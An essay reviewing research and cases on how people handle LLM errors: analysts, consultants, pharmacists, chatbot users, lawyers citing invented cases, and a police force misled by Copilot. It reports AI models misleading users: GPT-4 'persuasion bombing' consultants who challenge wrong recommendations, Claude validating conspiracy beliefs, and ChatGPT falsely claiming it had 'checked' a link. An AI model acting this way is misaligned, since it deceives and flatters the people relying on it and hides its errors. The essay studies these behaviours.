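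### Blaming the AI for a mistake one could have caught

Suppose an analyst gives her manager a wrong figure from an LLM and later explains that the LLM got it wrong. Her explanation is true, but if she doesn't mention that she failed to check the figure, she admits the error while excusing her own part in it. Lawyers have offered similar explanations for filing briefs with invented cases.

This kind of blame can also lead her to fix the wrong thing. Suppose that the LLM gets 5% of figures wrong and that checking the annual report catches nine out of ten of those errors. She could switch to an LLM that makes half as many mistakes, or keep the old one and start checking. The share of wrong figures in her notes would be

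old LLM, no checking: 5%

better LLM, no checking: 2.5%

old LLM, with checking: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%

If she decides the LLM was the whole problem, she will probably choose the better LLM and feel she has learned her lesson. But her notes will then have five times as many errors as if she had kept the old LLM and checked its figures.

Skipping the check is sometimes defensible, for instance if the analyst's manager gave her ten minutes or checking would have taken all day. The comparison test applies to this decision too. If she thinks not checking was reasonable, but an uninvolved coworker with the same information thinks it was careless, she may be rationalizing her reliance on the LLM even though she has stopped defending its answer.

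### Choosing the AI and being seen to use it

An analyst who chose to use an LLM might find its error harder to accept than one who had no choice. *Would I regret being different?* comes closest to testing this. Its 245 participants imagined being a new employee who had asked either an AI or a senior analyst for help with a report that the client then criticized. They rated their regret at about 4.1 out of 5 if they had asked the AI and 3.2 if they had asked the analyst. Regret over using the AI was 3.9 if others at the firm normally used AI and 4.3 if they normally asked an analyst.

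Participants also explained the decision in their own words. Those whose employee had used the AI were more likely to say it was quicker and easier, or that they had not wanted to bother an expert. Blaming the adviser stood out in only one group, whose employee had asked the senior analyst even though others at the firm used AI. The researchers think people feel more regret after using an AI because they find it harder to blame than a person. This explanation fits the bank studies, but participants had little to accuse the AI of, because the client had complained about a lack of insight rather than a false statement.

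The choice was part of the story, so participants explained someone else's decision as if it were their own. None of these experiments compares employees who chose to use an LLM with employees whose manager required it.

The evidence is better on whether people behave differently when others can see them using AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI recommendations and offered the best performers a second, better-paid job. When the evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator saw only their accuracy. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people relied on AI less when observed, even though no money or reputation was at stake.

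Their worry was justified. When Almog later had freelancers rate one another, they marked a person down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though they were paid to pick accurate partners.

Almog measured what people did before they knew of any error, so we can only infer how the findings apply to defending errors. People can blame the AI only if they admit they used it. If colleagues look down on AI use, the analyst may prefer to say that she misread a table. If she has presented the whole note as her own work, she may even defend the figure, because a close look at its source would reveal that she used an LLM. In a workplace that is relaxed about AI use, people might therefore blame the AI more often and defend wrong answers less often.

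### The same error with and without a stake

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these studies to the comparison test. In the experiment, 50 American pharmacists decided from photographs whether bottles contained the prescribed pills. In one part, the pharmacist decided first and the AI intervened only if it disagreed. After each bottle, pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

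Pharmacists were more forgiving of an AI error when they had made the same error themselves. Sometimes the AI classified a bottle as wrong when it held the right pills. If the pharmacist had correctly accepted the bottle, the AI interrupted with a mistaken objection. If the pharmacist had also rejected it, the AI stayed silent. Trust fell by 7.3 points more in the first situation than in the second (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 13.7).

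The pharmacists may have been protecting their pride, but there are two simpler explanations. A mistaken interruption is irritating and wastes time. Also, a bottle that both a pharmacist and an AI get wrong is probably a hard one, so the AI's error is weaker evidence of its general quality. In 93% of its wrong predictions, the AI had confused pills of the same color and shape. Kim and colleagues couldn't randomly assign whether the AI agreed with the pharmacist, because that depended on the pharmacist's decision. They also found no significant difference when the AI wrongly approved a bottle, which is the more dangerous mistake, but only 5% of bottles were of that kind. Most importantly, the pharmacists had decided before hearing from the AI, so they had not relied on it.

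In one of the bank studies, some of the 601 participants imagined being the employee on the team, and others read about the same employee as outsiders. With an AI teammate, people gave themselves 56 points of responsibility, while outsiders gave the employee 64. With a human teammate, the figures were 45 and 55. People judged themselves more leniently than outsiders did, but working with an AI did not increase that leniency. However, the participants were judging responsibility for an imaginary event, not whether an answer was wrong.

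In the last of their 2015 forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues paired each new participant with someone from the first experiment and showed them exactly what that person had seen. In the first experiment, people who had seen only their own forecasts were 0.23 points less confident in them, on a five-point scale, than people who had seen no forecasts. New participants who saw those same forecasts were 0.32 points less confident in the forecaster than new participants who saw none. The difference between the two drops is too small to show that people went easier on themselves, but people bet on the model less often when the alternative was their own forecasts than when it was a stranger's.

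None of these experiments showed the same AI error to both people who had relied on the answer and people who had not, so the full test still seems to be missing. The paired design would work well for this test if researchers randomly chose which partner submitted the AI's answer.

### When people correct, defend, shift blame or give up the tool

People may also leave an error alone because correcting it is tedious. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, some participants had to correct any AI error they flagged. This made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. They could avoid the extra work by not flagging the error, and weren't defending anything they had done. An analyst who would have to rewrite a note and email twelve people has a similar reason to decide that 12% is close enough.

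The table lists conditions that seem to make each response more likely. "Data" means an experiment measured something close to the response. "Inference" means the link to AI errors comes from reasoning or from experiments on something else.

| Response | More likely when | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | Correcting takes little work | Data on accepting suggestions (*Bias in the Loop*); inference for work already sent |
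| Correct the error | The evidence is conclusive | Inference |
| Defend the answer | The person made the same mistake | Data on trust, without random assignment (Kim and colleagues); inference for the answer itself |
| Defend the answer | The person has argued for it or worked hard on it | Inference from older experiments |
| Defend the answer | The person has hidden the use of AI | Inference from Almog |
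| Blame the AI | The outcome is bad instead of good | Data (Ren) |
| Blame the AI | The AI seems to have acted on its own | Data from observers (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*); inference for users |
| Give up the tool | It makes more errors | Data (Anthis and colleagues) |
| Give up the tool | The error is serious and recent | Data on trust (Freel and colleagues); inference for actual use |

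The evidence that people defend the AI's answer is the weakest, because all of it depends at least partly on inference. The evidence that people give up the tool is stronger, mainly because researchers can easily show people an error and then ask what they would pay to use the tool again. But even that evidence has limits, since participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment who learned after each puzzle whether they were right still adopted most of the wrong answers they saw.

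The same circumstance can also encourage one response and discourage another. If the error embarrasses the analyst, she has more reason to distrust the LLM but also more reason not to tell anyone about the mistake. She might stop using the LLM and leave the 12% figure in the note. An experimenter who measured only her trust in the LLM would conclude that she had responded well, even though her manager would still have the wrong figure.

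## Observing people at work with AI

One analyst might paste a wrong figure from an LLM without reading it. Another might doubt the figure, ask the LLM whether it is sure, and be reassured by a long explanation. An accuracy score counts both as the same error, but researchers could distinguish them using a log of what each analyst clicked and typed. The difference matters later, because the second analyst already has arguments to use when a colleague objects.

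Logs have gaps too. They record that someone stopped asking questions, but not whether she was convinced, tired or out of time.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) consultants by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyze a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how the model responded to 72 consultants who tried to validate its suggestions.

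Ferrazzi and Smith report in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* that these consultants checked the output by fact-checking its claims, exposing its flaws, or pushing back against it. An analyst who did the same with her revenue figure might ask where the 12% came from, point out that it doesn't fit the totals for the two years, or say she thinks the answer is 8%.

GPT-4 typically responded by arguing harder for its original recommendation. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and said it was making an effort, but still recommended the same thing. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments. Kellogg's team called this "persuasion bombing" and sorted the tactics by Aristotle's three means of persuasion. GPT-4's appeals to credibility included showing its calculations, describing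 its errors as minor, and replying that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. Its appeals to logic included comparisons with precise-looking figures. Its appeals to emotion included telling consultants that their assessment was correct and describing the work as something "we" were doing.

A consultant who asks one skeptical question may therefore come away with a table of figures, a comparison of the brands and answers to several objections. She can use all of this when a partner at her firm asks why she chose that brand, even if none of it is new evidence. She may also sincerely believe that she tested the recommendation. Ferrazzi and Smith argue that some people end up more convinced because they engaged more deeply. MIT Sloan Management Review, in its summary of the researchers' own article, *Validating LLM Output?*, warns that large amounts of unrequested data could lead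 users to override their expert judgment.

Most consultants may never have challenged GPT-4. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, not 72. The most likely explanation is that 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to check the model's output in the chat, which would mean that about 70% did not. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on auditing AI output, counts 132 attempts to check. That is about 3% of the 4,339 prompts, or an average of fewer than two attempts for each of the 72 consultants. Some of the others could have checked GPT-4's claims against the company data without mentioning it in the chat.

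A companion study by an overlapping team, which Walsh describes in *3 ways to use AI*, sorted 244 BCG consultants by how they worked with GPT-4 on what appears to be the same task. About 60% collaborated with it at every stage, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. Another 27% handed over nearly the whole task. The remaining 14% asked narrow questions, such as the formula for compound annual growth, and made the recommendation themselves. This last group was the most accurate, ahead even of the consultants who sometimes pushed back. But the consultants chose how to work, and those who asked narrow questions may have known more about business. Fortune (2026) published the researchers' own account of the study, which drew on nearly 5,000 interactions.

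Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, doubts that the brand task has a correct answer, and says that he too might defend his approach against a professor's expert judgment. He also argues that GPT-4 did what people asked, since a person told to validate an answer would argue for it too. This objection about GPT-4 is the more serious one, because many of the consultants' prompts asked for clarification or justification, and a longer justification is a reasonable response. The replies would be more worrying if GPT-4 defended wrong recommendations as vigorously as right ones, because users could not then judge from its confidence whether it was right. Testing this requires a similar task on which the model's first answer is right.

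GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and the finding needs testing on current models. More recent research has at least linked persuasion to inaccuracy. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Additional training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the models to provide more information, and where they made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. However, the participants were hearing arguments about politics and were not checking the models' work.

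### What people did before they missed an error

In the consultant study, researchers read what people typed. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also recorded how they scrolled, clicked, copied, pasted and paused. Their 77 participants did three kinds of task with a version of GPT-4 that gave planted errors:

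- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the LLM and once without it. The LLM gave a wrong ranking.
- They summarized a 700-word scientific article. The LLM's summary contained 11 altered facts.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The LLM had 20 false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could use a search engine. The researchers had told the LLM to justify its errors plausibly if anyone asked about them. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by how many of the errors remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's scores with and without the LLM.

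Software then cut the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 consistently predicted overreliance, and 18 of those were associated with especially high or low overreliance. Liu and colleagues found five patterns in those 18 groups.

| Behavior | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
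| Starting work (summary, trip) | – | Read the task page carefully first |
| Consulting the LLM (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Doubting (ranking) | Paused, questioned the LLM and then accepted its answer | – |

The last pattern is the most relevant to rationalization, though it covers only nine people. One of them asked for a ranking, explained why they disagreed with it, and reported that the LLM "convinced me". The group's questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good objection to the LLM's ranking of matches as crucial there. These participants noticed that something was wrong, but an accuracy score would not have distinguished them from people who noticed nothing. Liu and colleagues say the participants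 failed to look for outside sources, perhaps because of time pressure, weak motivation or the LLM's persuasiveness. The researchers had instructed the LLM to stand by its errors, so the experiment shows how some people react when a model does this but doesn't measure how often models do it.

The other patterns are harder to interpret. The score attached to each stretch of activity is the person's score for the entire task, so the logs don't link a particular paste to a particular error. The scores for the summary and the trip also count an error as avoided if the participant never used that part of the LLM's answer. Someone who wrote half of the summary herself might avoid five or six of the 11 errors without spotting any of them. Some people with low overreliance reported writing most of the summary themselves and borrowing a few of GPT's sentences. This protected them from the errors, but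 it isn't evidence that they checked GPT's answer.

Liu and colleagues also asked participants to describe their strategies after each task, but these descriptions have the same weakness as other reasons people give afterwards. In pilot tests, the team had asked people to think aloud as they worked, but unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found it a burden. Researchers can use the logs to identify some false accounts, such as when someone claims to have checked admission prices online but never left the chat.

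### Holding a chatbot to account

Some people do recognize that an answer is wrong and confront the chatbot about it. Erdal (2025) looked for such confrontations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, for a master's thesis at Radboud University titled *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*. Erdal found 24 conversations in which the user dealt with an obvious error over several messages, and analyzed excerpts from six in detail.

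Users held the chatbot to account in four ways. They told it something they knew that contradicted its answer, tested it with a question they could already answer, suggested an explanation for the error (for instance, by asking whether it had hallucinated or deceived them), or complained to it directly.

The title of the thesis comes from a user's complaint to ChatGPT, which kept giving broken links when asked for the driver page for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT apologized and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked the link. Erdal calls this performative accountability, meaning that the chatbot produces what sounds like an account of its conduct because the user has treated it as answerable. Erdal thinks such an account is bound to mislead because a language model has no memory of why it generated an earlier reply. A newer chatbot with web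 access might have opened the page, but a record of its searches would be better evidence of that than its apology.

Users may defend themselves with an excuse that the LLM invented. Suppose the analyst challenges the LLM about the 12% figure, and it replies that the company may have revised its accounts since the summary. She can now tell her manager that the figure was right at the time. She may simply have trusted the LLM's excuse too much, but if she would have dismissed the same excuse from a coworker's chatbot, she is probably rationalizing.

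Erdal selected conversations in which the user had recognized an error and kept responding to it. These conversations can show how people confront a chatbot, but not how common confrontation is. Someone who quietly fixed the mistake, closed the chat or defended the answer elsewhere would not appear in the sample.

### Distorted beliefs and regret in 1.5 million conversations

Estimating how common something is takes a much larger and less selective sample. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, from Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against those values.

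Of the 1.5 million conversations in the sample, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort beliefs. The team then looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user adopting a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018% (about 270).

The two groups reacted very differently. Users with distorted beliefs had typically accepted conspiracy theories or similar claims that Claude had validated, which led some to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most still expressed belief rather than regret. In the other group, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately. Some told Claude that the message "wasn't me" or that it had made them do stupid things, admitting the mistake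 but shifting part of the blame. One possible reason for the difference is that people quickly see when a message has upset a partner, but may never get a clear test of a conspiracy theory.

User ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with signs of distorted beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of regretted actions received a much smaller share. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm also had above-average ratings. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful answers would therefore notice those that users regretted acting on but miss many that users still believed. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical.

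Continuing to believe a false claim isn't always rationalizing. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a friend later produced evidence against the belief or how the user responded. They also could not tell what the user would have believed without Claude. But in some of the severe cases, users treated every event as further proof of a conspiracy, so nothing could count as evidence against it. These users were often in distress, and their reasoning may have had little to do with defending an earlier choice to rely on an AI.

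Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, because many people never return to the chat to say that something went wrong. But even a few classification mistakes can substantially change the measured rate of a rare event. If the classifier wrongly found distorted beliefs in one of every 5,000 conversations, those mistakes would account for 0.02 percentage points of the reported 0.048%, or about two-fifths. The researchers warn against treating the figures as precise.

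The rates are also a poor measure of errors like the analyst's. Fewer than 1% of conversations about software development had a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. But the team counts failing to correct a mistaken statistic as only mild, so an LLM could get revenue figures wrong every day without affecting the reported rates much.

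### Agreement and resistance

The consultants used a model that kept to its original answer, whereas Claude agreed with what many of its users already thought. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs, and that fabrication was rare. Users usually sought the validation and then built on it. Ferrazzi and Smith describe a Stanford study in which 11 AI models affirmed people's actions substantially more often than humans did, and people often preferred the more agreeable models. Users may not see this as a problem. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that people sometimes treat exaggerated agreement as ordinary help.

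Sycophancy and resistance can both encourage rationalization, but in users with opposite attitudes. If the analyst wants to keep the 12% figure, she can ask whether it would be right with currency changes excluded, and a sycophantic model will help her build the case. If she is ready to drop the figure, the same model will probably agree, but a resistant model, which defends its own answers, may talk her out of her doubts. She may then repeat its arguments to her colleague.

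A single AI reply can flatter the person and defend the AI's answer. GPT-4 did this when it told a consultant that their assessment was correct and then repeated its recommendation. Models also vary in how they respond to challenges. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs wrongly backed down, and other research in which they stuck to plain errors.

In either case, the reply is worth little as evidence if the model would have given it anyway. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that 12% is right and asks the LLM whether it is sure. Let a be the chance that it defends a right answer and b the chance that it defends a wrong one. After a defense, the chance that 12% is right should be

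0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b).

Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that an LLM's answer of 12% is right, and she questions it. If the LLM defends right answers 95% of the time and wrong ones 90% of the time, hearing it defend this answer should raise her estimate only to 71%. But if she assumes that it defends wrong answers only 30% of the time, she will put the chance at 88%. Now suppose she says she thinks the answer is 8%, and the LLM gives in. If it gives in 80% of the time when it was right and 90% when it was wrong, the chance that 12% is right falls only from 70% to about 67%. She would learn far more from checking the annual report than from either reply.

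RLHF could contribute to sycophancy because it rewards answers that people like. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with a preference model, which predicts human judgments and can stand in for them during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral judgment for them. On these prompts, choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of harmful replies.

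### Separating the model's arguments from the user's stake

A consultant who stands by a wrong recommendation after a long exchange with GPT-4 may have found its arguments convincing, or she may be reluctant to abandon work she has already done. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers need the comparison test to tell them apart.

Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. People in the first group would work with the LLM, challenge its recommendation and submit their own recommendation under their names. Each person in the second group would read one of these conversations in full. Those in the third would read only the LLM's first answer and the user's challenge. All three groups would spend equal time on the company's data. They would then read the same expert criticism of the LLM's recommendation and privately estimate the chance that the LLM's recommendation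 was right.

Suppose the average estimates were 60% for the users, 50% for people who read the full conversation, and 30% for people who read only the beginning. The LLM's later arguments would account for the 20-point gap between the two groups of readers. The 10-point gap between the users and the full readers would suggest rationalization, although some of it could come from taking part in the conversation rather than reading it. Researchers could check this by adding a fourth group that talked to the LLM but never submitted anything.

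## Court records and public cases of defended AI errors

Lawyers who file material that an AI invented often have to explain it to a judge in writing. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline and cited court decisions that did not exist. The airline's lawyers said they could not find the decisions, and in April 2023 the judge asked for copies. The passenger's lawyers filed what looked like copies, but ChatGPT had written those too. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean early.

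### What lawyers tell judges

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, or false content that an AI presents as fact. The database covers invented cases, false quotations and misleading accounts of real cases, according to the research center Stanford CIS. By June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, it listed more than 1,600 cases, over 1,100 of them in American courts.

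The database mostly records what went wrong and how the court punished it. For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, reporters looked for the lawyers' excuses. They started from the database when it held just over 410 cases, obtained court records for dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized, and contacted some of the lawyers, though few replied.

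The reporters found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. At least six of the 18 said someone else, such as a paralegal, law clerk or freelance lawyer, had drafted the document. An Indiana lawyer mainly blamed the court for giving him three days to file. A Texas lawyer described email failures, an absent assistant and his own frustration, and attached a $480 computer repair bill that included work on a printer and on screen brightness.

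Many of these explanations may be true. One New York lawyer said that her husband's recent death had affected her concentration, but took full responsibility for not checking the citations. Being busy, ill or bereaved explains why a lawyer failed to check a draft, but the lawyer is still responsible for the failure. Hoeflich (2026), in *Defending & Preventing AI Hallucination*, reports that no lawyer has yet avoided sanctions by pointing out that somebody else wrote the document. Courts generally hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. Claiming ignorance has not worked either. An Oklahoma lawyer said he had asked ChatGPT to make a brief more persuasive and did not know that it would alter the citations. The judge accepted that he had not been deceitful but still sanctioned him for recklessness.

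Other lawyers minimize the error. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. If the fakes were the other 10%, the judges would have had to check about 230 citations to find them. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction, noting that many of the fake cases appeared in papers the lawyer filed after learning of the problem. In another appeal, reported by Above the Law, a lawyer conceded that some of his cases were not real but told the judges that this was "not germane".

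A lawyer's explanation can also change while the lawyer keeps denying that the error was serious. According to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, a California lawyer first called nonexistent and misquoted cases "minor" and "typographical" errors. The lawyer later suggested a mistake in copying handwritten notes, blamed "human error" in a separate declaration, and finally admitted culpability. Schwitzgebel and Ellis would see these shifting reasons as a sign of rationalization, though the lawyer may not have believed any of them.

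Some lawyers admit the error but also mention something in mitigation. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* reports that a lawyer who had used AI to draft a brief for the first time wrote that he had not double-checked the quotations and called this an "inexcusable error". He added that the cases may still have generally supported his side. According to Hoeflich, the elite firm Sullivan & Cromwell expressed deep regret to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 over invented citations and misquoted decisions, and said that its AI policies had not been followed.

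A lawyer who apologizes for citing made-up cases may do it again. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the state's supreme court that he would not cite made-up cases again, then cited nonexistent ones at the end of the next sentence.

### Whether candor pays

*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) compared what happened to lawyers who responded in different ways after an error came to light. From Charlotin's database, Feldman took 100 of the most recent resolved American matters involving lawyers. For a stricter sample, he kept those with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough information about the lawyer's response.

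Nearly every lawyer whose original error was highly significant suffered a serious consequence. Serious consequences were also much more common among lawyers who gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or introduced new inaccuracies, and much less common among those who promptly admitted the error.

This pattern could arise even if judges ignored candor completely, because a small mistake is easier to admit. Suppose that 50 lawyers make minor errors and 50 make serious ones. Forty of the first group promptly admit the error, but only 20 of the second group do. Judges then punish 20% of the minor errors and 90% of the serious ones, whatever the lawyer says afterwards. The share of lawyers punished would be

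prompt admission: (0.2 × 40 + 0.9 × 20) / 60 ≈ 43%

no prompt admission: (0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 30) / 40 ≈ 73%

Candor would seem to cut the risk by 30 points even though it had no effect. To rule this out, Feldman would need to compare lawyers whose errors were equally serious, but 100 cases leave few lawyers in each group.

Judges' written decisions provide better evidence that candor matters, because judges sometimes say what they would have done if a lawyer had been honest. The most detailed example is *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

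### Invented cases described as typing errors

Mike Sethi and William Rounds, two immigration lawyers in California, represented a family seeking asylum. Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out these errors in their reply.

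Rounds came across the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing and told Sethi. Sethi then asked the court to correct what he called "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. Their names are similar to those of the invented cases, but the volume and page numbers differ, and one is from a different year. Neither supports the main points Sethi had cited the invented cases for. He also asked the court to change a word in the brief, apparently because *Lai* does not mention affidavits, but he overlooked a second place where the brief made the same claim. He did not mention the false quotations.

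The judges asked about the errors at the hearing in October 2025. Rounds said they looked like a copy-and-paste mistake. He then said three times that nobody had used AI, and conceded only after further questions that AI use was "possible". A law graduate without a license had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited.

The court ordered both men to explain why it should not discipline them. They now accepted that AI was probably the source and apologized, but insisted they had sincerely believed a typing error was to blame because their firm banned AI. They also argued that the replacement cases did support the brief, "however marginal" the support.

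A ban on AI is a fair reason to start out doubting that someone used it. Suppose that Rounds thought there was only a 5% chance that a brief writer had broken the rule. Suppose also that an AI is 100 times as likely as a typist to produce a citation with a plausible name, the wrong volume and the wrong page. After seeing the citation, he should have put the chance that AI was responsible at

(0.05 × 100) / (0.05 × 100 + 0.95) ≈ 84%.

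The factor of 100 is a guess, but even a factor of 10 gives 34%, which is far too high to justify a flat denial. The judges similarly wrote that even if Rounds did not yet know about the AI, he could not have known for a fact that nobody had used it.

Copying may still have played some part. Sethi had cited the same nonexistent "Eduardo v. Garland", with the same volume and page, in a brief for another client, so someone at the firm could have pasted it from one brief into the other. But that would not explain where the invented case came from.

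In June 2026, the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before it for six months. For two years, they must also state in every filing, under penalty of perjury, whether they used AI. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they asked to correct the brief. They attributed the severity of the punishment to the lawyers' repeated lack of candor and wrote that they were not punishing the use of AI. Even after the court had threatened discipline, Sethi's correction to the other client's brief described the invented cases only as "errors".

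The order calls the lawyers' defense of the replacement cases "post-hoc rationalizations". The judges meant something closer to a cover story, because they inferred that both men already knew the errors were not typographical when they asked for the correction. If so, the lawyers were lying rather than deceiving themselves. But the judges had no direct evidence of what the men believed. They inferred it from how implausible the excuse was, and said Rounds's reading of *Udo* was either grossly incompetent or knowingly deceptive.

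### The football match that never happened

Investigators could find out more about who knew what in the West Midlands Police case. On October 16, 2025, a Safety Advisory Group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on event safety, barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The group acted mainly on advice from the police. After heavy public criticism, the police gave the group a longer written report on October 24. According to that report, Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but the two clubs did not play each other then.

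On December 1, the police chief, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs, that any suggestion of "invention or conspiracy" was completely wrong, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He accepted that the West Ham match was a mistake and said it came from "social media scraping". When asked whether that meant an AI search, he answered "No, not at all", as quoted in Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job*.

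The MPs recalled Guildford on January 6, 2026. In the Home Affairs Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), he says "We do not use AI" and gives a new explanation. He said an officer had found nothing in the national football database and had "basically googled" the last match. When the committee's chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford replied that he understood it was just a Google search. His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, also said AI had played no part.

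Three days later, the writer of a police letter published by UK Parliament learned that the force's intelligence manager had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to look up Maccabi's last match in Britain, according to the letter. Guildford wrote to the committee on January 12 that Copilot had produced the false result. He offered a "profound apology", according to Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*, and said he had honestly believed his earlier evidence.

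On January 14, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, published his preliminary findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. He wrote that Guildford had also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report. Another interviewee said clearly that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford retired soon afterwards, and his temporary successor suspended Copilot across the force, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published on February 22, the Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on January 6. But people within the force had disclosed it by then. The committee criticized his "remarkable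 lack of professional curiosity", since it had asked him about AI five weeks earlier and he had not found out the answer.

Like the lawyers in California, Guildford stopped defending the false content fairly easily but defended an account of where it had come from. He attributed it first to social media and then to Google, denying both times that AI had been used. If he was simply repeating what his staff had told him, he may have had no evidence of his own to judge leniently. The person who used Copilot had a reason to keep quiet, because the force had not authorized it. Parallel Parliament (2026), a record of debates, includes an MP's remark that the force was still considering whether to allow AI at the time. The brief writer in California had apparently broken a ban too. Both cases fit the idea that people who have hidden their use of AI find its errors harder to admit, but this is so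 far only an inference from Almog's experiments. No one has reported why either user stayed silent.

### Evidence gathered for a decision already made

Copilot's output may also have helped the police justify a decision they had already made. On October 8, the commander in charge asked the Safety Advisory Group to review whether away fans should attend. The next day, the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. The commander's reply on October 10 contained doubtful claims about violence at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and some of those claims came from an AI search. According to the committee's report, the police hardened their evidence over the following two weeks until some of it was false.

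O'Hara rejected the suggestion that officers had looked for reasons to support a ban. He told the MPs that officers did the search that produced the West Ham match early on, when the police still expected to host the Maccabi fans. If he was right, that error was an ordinary failure to check, although the police later repeated it in a report meant to support the ban.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of October 24. All except the West Ham match made the trouble in Amsterdam look worse or the Maccabi fans more threatening. For example, the report mentioned 5,000 Dutch officers, but the Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. It also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The only case the Dutch police knew of was a Maccabi fan who was thrown into a canal. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some mistakes that favored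 the fans. Cooke attributed the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already thinks.

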